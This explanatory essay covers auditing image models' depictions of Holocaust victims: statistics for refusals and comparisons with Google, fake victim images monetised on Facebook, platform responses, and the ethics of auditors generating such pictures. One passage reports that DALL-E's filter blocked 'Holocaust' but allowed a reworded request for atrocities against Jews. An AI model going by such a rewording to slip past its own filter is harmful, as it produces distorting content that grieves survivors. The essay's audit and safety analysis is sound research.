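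In the invented set, about 35% of these draws (0.9^10) would leave out the crowd and put the share of women at 100%. The rest would include the crowd at least once and give 27% or less. Ten pictures like these are too few for a reliable count by face. A standard formula that treated the 49 faces as independent would give an interval of about 14% to 39%, which hides this uncertainty.

### When a request produces no picture

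When a model refuses some requests, an auditor's percentages depend on whether the total is the number of requests or the number of images produced. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested whether image models will make hateful pictures of animal-like characters. Its 14,250 requests produced 13,124 images, of which 12,584 were hateful. That is 95.9% of the images but 88.3% of the requests.

Choosing whether to calculate rates per image or per request can reverse a ranking. When the researchers asked for images from text alone, every picture that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 made was hateful, compared with 97.8% for the open-weight model Z-Image-Turbo. But GPT Image 2 produced a picture for only 66.6% of the requests, while Z-Image-Turbo produced one for all of them. GPT Image 2 therefore looks slightly worse per image, although it produced hateful pictures for about a third fewer requests.

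It is also unknown whether the refused pictures would have shown atrocity context. In an invented audit, a product refuses 100 of 400 requests, and 225 of the 300 images it makes (75%) show atrocity context. If none of the refused pictures would have shown it, the share over all requests is 225 / 400, or 56%. If all of them would have, the share is 325 / 400, or 81%.

If no requests had been refused, the share would have to lie between 56% and 81%, whatever the reason for the refusals. The width of this range always equals the refusal rate, so if a product refuses 60% of requests, an audit can show little about what its model would draw. A larger sample doesn't narrow this range. With 400 requests, sampling error widens it further, to about 51% to 85%.

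Filters presumably block scenes of atrocity more often than portraits, so an auditor can argue that the true figure is more likely to be in the upper half of the range. The report should make clear that this argument rests on an assumption about the filter.

Users received a picture of an atrocity for 56% of their requests. Of the pictures they received, 75% showed an atrocity. The underlying model would have shown one for between 56% and 81% of requests.

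### Comparing generated and retrieved images

An auditor who wants to know whether a model shows fewer women than Google should report the difference between the two shares with a confidence interval. In another invented example, a model refuses 100 of 400 requests for "a Holocaust victim" and makes 300 pictures of one adult each, 90 of them women (30%). Google's results for several wordings include 200 different photographs of one adult, 80 of them women (40%). The difference is −10 percentage points, and its standard error is

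√(0.3 × 0.7 / 300 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.044

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −18.5 to −1.5 points. The model therefore appears to show fewer women than Google, but the gap could be trivial or large.

This calculation treats the 200 photographs as a sample of what Google might return. If the auditor only wants to compare the model with the results Google returned that day, the second term under the square root drops out and the interval narrows to between −15.2 and −4.8. For pictures of groups, the auditor can bootstrap the two sets separately and calculate the difference each time, keeping all copies of a photograph together.

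Neither interval covers labelling errors, which can create a difference by themselves. Suppose women are 40% of the people in both sets, and the software labels every man correctly. If it recognises 99% of women in the model's sharp pictures but only 80% in Google's blurred photographs, it will report 39.6% women for the model and 32% for Google. The auditor therefore has to measure the software's accuracy on each set separately.

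Refusals add to the uncertainty. Women appear in 90 of the 300 pictures the model made, but if it had produced a picture for all 400 requests, the total could have been anywhere from 90 to 190. Women's share would then be between 22.5% and 47.5%, or from 17.5 points below Google's 40% to 7.5 points above it. The auditor can say that women appeared in a smaller share of the pictures users received than of Google's results, but can't tell whether this would still be true without the refusals, because the filter may have blocked more pictures of women than of men.

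## What harm do invented pictures of victims do, and may an auditor make them?

An audit with a few hundred requests per prompt produces thousands of pictures of invented victims. Since spring 2025, memorial institutions have been objecting to such pictures appearing on social media, where people mistake them for photographs.

### Children on Facebook

In May 2025, journalists at the Israeli news site Newsru.co.il noticed a series of Facebook posts that each paired a portrait of a beautiful, well-dressed child with a short biography of a Holocaust victim. Fact-checkers at Provereno then found nearly a dozen pages with such posts. Their investigation, republished in English as EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), dates the surge to late April or early May. The names often came from Yad Vashem's database of victims, but most of the dates, places and touching details were invented. Posts about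 Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in 1928 and killed at Auschwitz in 1943, used several different portraits. The database lists only two women with similar names, born in 1889 and 1909.

Other posts started from real photographs. According to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*, a page called "90's History" copied the Auschwitz Memorial's posts but replaced the pictures. It swapped the grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman deported in 1942, for a polished portrait. It showed Léon Gorfinkel, a French child murdered at Auschwitz, with a cake at an invented birthday party. The Memorial called this "a profound act of disrespect" and reported it to Meta, Facebook's owner, which replied that the posts broke none of its policies.

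One viral picture shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle. The post names her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. In July 2025, CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm*, a report from the news agency AFP, stated that no such victim existed. It added that, according to Yad Vashem, a girl called Hanni Lore or Hannelore Kaufmann lived in western Germany and died at Sobibor. Six months later, Lehn and Yvon's *Clickbait and ‘AI slop’ distort memory of Holocaust*, also for AFP, stated that there was no record of her. The girl in the picture is invented, but the later correction left out the real child of that name who was murdered.

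### Payment and policy

A BBC investigation in August 2025 traced many of the pictures to people in Pakistan who advised one another on how to earn money from Facebook, which pays some users for popular posts. One claimed to have made $20,000 from such schemes, a figure the BBC could not verify. Another estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could bring in $1,000 a month if it attracted Western viewers. He did not make Holocaust pictures himself and at first did not know the word "Holocaust". Provereno calculated that a single post with nearly 12,000 likes, comments and shares could have earned about $77.

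The BBC describes an international network, while Provereno found little sign of central management and concluded that separate page owners were stealing one another's successful posts. Both can be right if the owners share advice but work for themselves.

On 13 January 2026, the date Rinke and Mackenzie give in their Reuters report, German memorials and archives published an open letter to the platforms. The signatories include the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Dachau and Ravensbrück, and the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on the victims of Nazi persecution. They attribute some of the pictures to people who want clicks and others to people who want to blur the facts or reverse the roles of victim and perpetrator. They ask the platforms to:

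- work with memorials, archives and experts on detecting misinformation about the Holocaust
- act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for complaints
- let users report such content as misinformation
- exclude the accounts that spread it from every payment programme
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing

No American platform had replied to the letter by the end of January, according to *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop" rewriting history* (CBS News, 2026). TikTok replied that it wanted to stop paying the accounts and introduce automated checks. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported the letter and reminded the platforms of their obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised a platform over these posts.

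Meta's rules allowed the fakes to stay up. Its director of content policy told a conference that the company removes Holocaust denial and distortion because they are antisemitic, not because they are false (Jewish Insider, 2026). A flattering portrait of an invented girl is false but not hateful, so that policy does not cover it. A Meta help page also required labels for realistic video and audio but exempted still images. When the BBC sent Meta examples, the company removed several pages and groups for spam and impersonation but said the pictures themselves did not break its content rules.

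Pressure also came from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In March 2026, in a case about the previous year's war between Israel and Iran, the Board asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*). By September, its criticism had become much sharper, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

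Meta changed its policy on 2 December 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that realistic AI-generated images on Facebook and Instagram now need a label, and that unlabelled ones will be shown to fewer people. Hutchinson (2026) adds in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook will restrict the entire profile or page of anyone who repeatedly omits the label. The memorials asked for more than this, since Meta will limit unlabelled fakes rather than remove them and still allows labelled ones. The change may still reduce the income from unlabelled fakes, because Facebook pays for engagement.

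How much harm the pictures do depends largely on whether Meta can detect them. In the 100 posts from summer 2026 that Possin analysed, Meta had labelled 52% of the images and only 16% of the videos. None of the posts went viral, and half had 115 likes or fewer. He considers the number of posts a bigger problem than the reach of any one of them.

### Why so many girls?

Girls and children stand out in the news reports, which describe Hannelore on her tricycle, a girl with a violin and another knitting. No count shows that girls predominate. Possin's count covers minors but not gender, and journalists may have picked the most striking cases.

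Even a reliable count would not reveal whom a model shows by default, because a page owner who wants a girl can ask for one. If the prompt leaves the choice open, girls can still get most of the views because of which pictures the owner posts and which ones Facebook shows more widely. Suppose a model shows a girl in 10 of every 100 pictures, and the owner posts all 10 but only 18 of the other 90. Girls then make up 36% of the posts. If Facebook shows each picture of a girl to three times as many people as each of the others, girls account for 62.5% of the views. Owners who copy their most viewed posts will post even more girls next time.

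Mistakes that nobody had a reason to request are better evidence of what a model does by itself. The Auschwitz museum told AFP that someone had remade its post about a Polish man with a picture of an Asian man. Page owners hoping to stir the emotions of Western readers are unlikely to have asked for that, so the model or a prompt-rewriting step may have introduced it. This is a single case, though, and the prompt is unknown.

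### Memory, empathy and trust

The best-documented harm is to survivors and their families, and it occurs even if everyone else recognises the pictures as fake. Camp guards took Chajka Brander's photographs from her, and at 100, when AFP reported on the fakes, she no longer remembered what her murdered father looked like. Her granddaughter said the posts felt almost like mockery, as if the loss could be artificially recreated. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) describes posts that give living and recently deceased survivors false faces. Peter Kraus, a retired doctor, saw a fake picture of himself at eight without the glasses he wore, above a life story with the false claim that he was sent to Auschwitz.

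Many viewers probably don't recognise an invented picture. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) collects several experiments on telling synthetic pictures from real ones. Participants were wrong about 39% of the time in one experiment and about half the time in another with 1,276 people, which is no better than guessing if half the pictures are fake. These tests did not use historical photographs. Old-fashioned grain and blur might make the task even harder by hiding a model's errors.

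A fake can also alter what people remember of a real picture. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people looked at photographs, did an unrelated task, and then saw either the same pictures again or versions that AI had edited or animated. Those who saw videos made from edited pictures reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. Someone who has seen the real photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong and then comes across the polished one is in a similar position. The experiment is less informative about people who have never seen the original, and it did not test beliefs about historical events.

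The evidence on whether fakes reduce trust in authentic photographs is anecdotal. The Auschwitz museum's spokesman told the BBC that people had begun leaving comments under its real photographs saying they were AI-generated. The memorials made the same point more generally in their letter, but nobody appears to have counted such comments or compared them with comments from before 2025. In *Can AI make Hitler cry?*, Rosenthal (2025) found that survivors and their children were sceptical of AI-generated material about the Holocaust, while the third and fourth generations trusted it more. Rosenthal asked about attitudes but did not test whether exposure to fakes changes them.

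No one appears to have tested whether seeing invented victims makes viewers feel more or less for real ones. Researchers could randomly assign people to see authentic photographs, labelled fakes or unlabelled fakes. A week later, they could show everyone new authentic photographs and ask whether the photographs are real and how they feel about the people in them. They would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share who believe the photographs are real. They would also have to tell everyone afterwards which pictures were fake.

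### The case against making more

Unlike the Facebook posts, an auditor's pictures stay on a protected disk, so they deceive nobody and earn no money. The memorials' letter is about content that platforms spread as if it were history, and its signatories say that AI can be useful in education.

But some of the objection applies even when nobody is deceived. If it is offensive to recreate a family's loss artificially, an audit does so 400 times per prompt. Makhortykh's UNESCO paper *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) also raises the problem of consent, because photographs from concentration camps can become training data without the agreement of the people in them. Many of those people did not agree to be photographed either, and a generated image of a prisoner may draw on their faces even when nobody can recognise them.

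Good intentions alone don't make a depiction of a victim acceptable. Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, condemned a project by Germany's Social Democrats as sacrilege because it used AI to make a woman persecuted by the Nazis speak. At Britain's National Holocaust Centre, visitors can "talk to" survivors the centre interviewed. Its director told AFP that his rule is to treat the technology as if it were the real person. An auditor can't follow that rule, because generated victims are not based on anyone who sat for an interview.

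The argument for letting auditors make these pictures is that a model's default can't be corrected until someone has seen it. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) uses the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for misrepresentation that arises from ordinary requests, without any intention to distort. In a 2025 survey he describes, 18.6% of American and 12.7% of German respondents had used AI chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. If a product shows only male prisoners, each person who asks for a picture sees one image and cannot notice the pattern.

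Refusing all such requests would make the audit unnecessary, but filters miss some of them. The UNESCO paper reports that DALL-E's filter reacted to the word "Holocaust" but allowed a request for atrocities against Jews in the 20th century. Companies could test their own models, and probably should, but outsiders would then have to trust the companies' results.

This reply justifies making only as many pictures as the question requires. If the first 100 single-person pictures include five women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, and the auditor doesn't need 300 more to conclude that the share is far below half. The auditor has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise they could stop whenever the result looked interesting. The reply also depends on someone using the findings, so the auditor should send them to the company and not only to a journal. Under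 these conditions, an auditor can defend running a small, closed audit but not publishing a gallery of the results.

### What each safeguard costs

Some safeguards make an audit harder for others to check or repeat.

| Safeguard | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|
| No real names, uploaded photographs or requests for a likeness | None for the remaining prompts, but nobody learns how models alter archive photographs |
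| Restricted storage with a deletion date | Other researchers need permission to relabel the pictures, and can't do so after deletion |
| Permanent marking | Face-analysis software may give different results on marked copies |
| Published counts instead of pictures | Readers can check the arithmetic but not the labels |
| Consultation with memorials | A team with other advisers may use different prompts |
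| Care for coders | The people who finish the work may label differently from those who stop |

A model may produce a near-copy of a real photograph even when the prompt names no one. Checking for near-copies with a public reverse image search would give the pictures to another company. Comparing them with archive copies on the auditor's own computer is safer, but will miss photographs that the archive doesn't have. A hosted product may also keep copies of the pictures, so the auditor should switch off any setting that lets the company train on them.

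Auditors lose little by deleting pictures made with an open-weight model, since other researchers can remake them from the published seeds and settings. Publishing these details also shows others how to make the pictures, but they could generate similar ones anyway. With a hosted product, the saved pictures may be the only evidence left once the company retires the model. A memorial or university archive could keep them encrypted for, say, ten years and let approved researchers relabel them on site.

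A mark across the middle of a picture is hard to remove but may cover a face, while one in an added border leaves the picture intact but is easy to crop out. The auditor can label the unmarked original, record its digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if the file changes), and let only marked copies leave the secure store. Anyone later given access to the original can use the fingerprint to check that it hasn't changed.

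Besides totals, an auditor could publish a table with one row per request, giving the prompt, model version, outcome and each coder's labels, so that readers could recalculate every percentage. The table could also give the positions of the boxes around people, which would show whether a picture was a portrait or a crowd without showing anyone's face. The Hamburg memorial foundation did use a fake picture, captioned as AI-generated, to illustrate its announcement of Possin's study. But a caption is easily lost when someone copies a picture, so an auditor who needs an example should put the label in the image itself.

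Memorials should see the prompts before the auditor runs them. If they could veto prompts after seeing the results, the published set might leave out whatever was most embarrassing or upsetting. For the same reason, the auditor should list any rejected prompts and why they were rejected. Possin notes that memorial staff rarely have time for systematic analysis, which is a good reason to pay them for this work. German memorials can't speak for the families of Srebrenica, who need their own say over prompts about that massacre, and none of these groups can consent on behalf of the dead.

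Coders have to look at every picture, which takes one person 60 hours for an audit of 7,200 images at 30 seconds each. Where software labels reliably, people can check a sample instead. The auditor should offer coders short sessions, a clear warning beforehand and the right to stop without losing pay. Small or blurred pictures would be easier to bear, but they would make it harder to tell women from men. If coders whose families were persecuted are more likely to stop, the remaining labels may reflect a narrower group of viewers. If the auditor gives each coder the pictures in a different random order and records who labelled what, other researchers can check whether the results shifted as people left.
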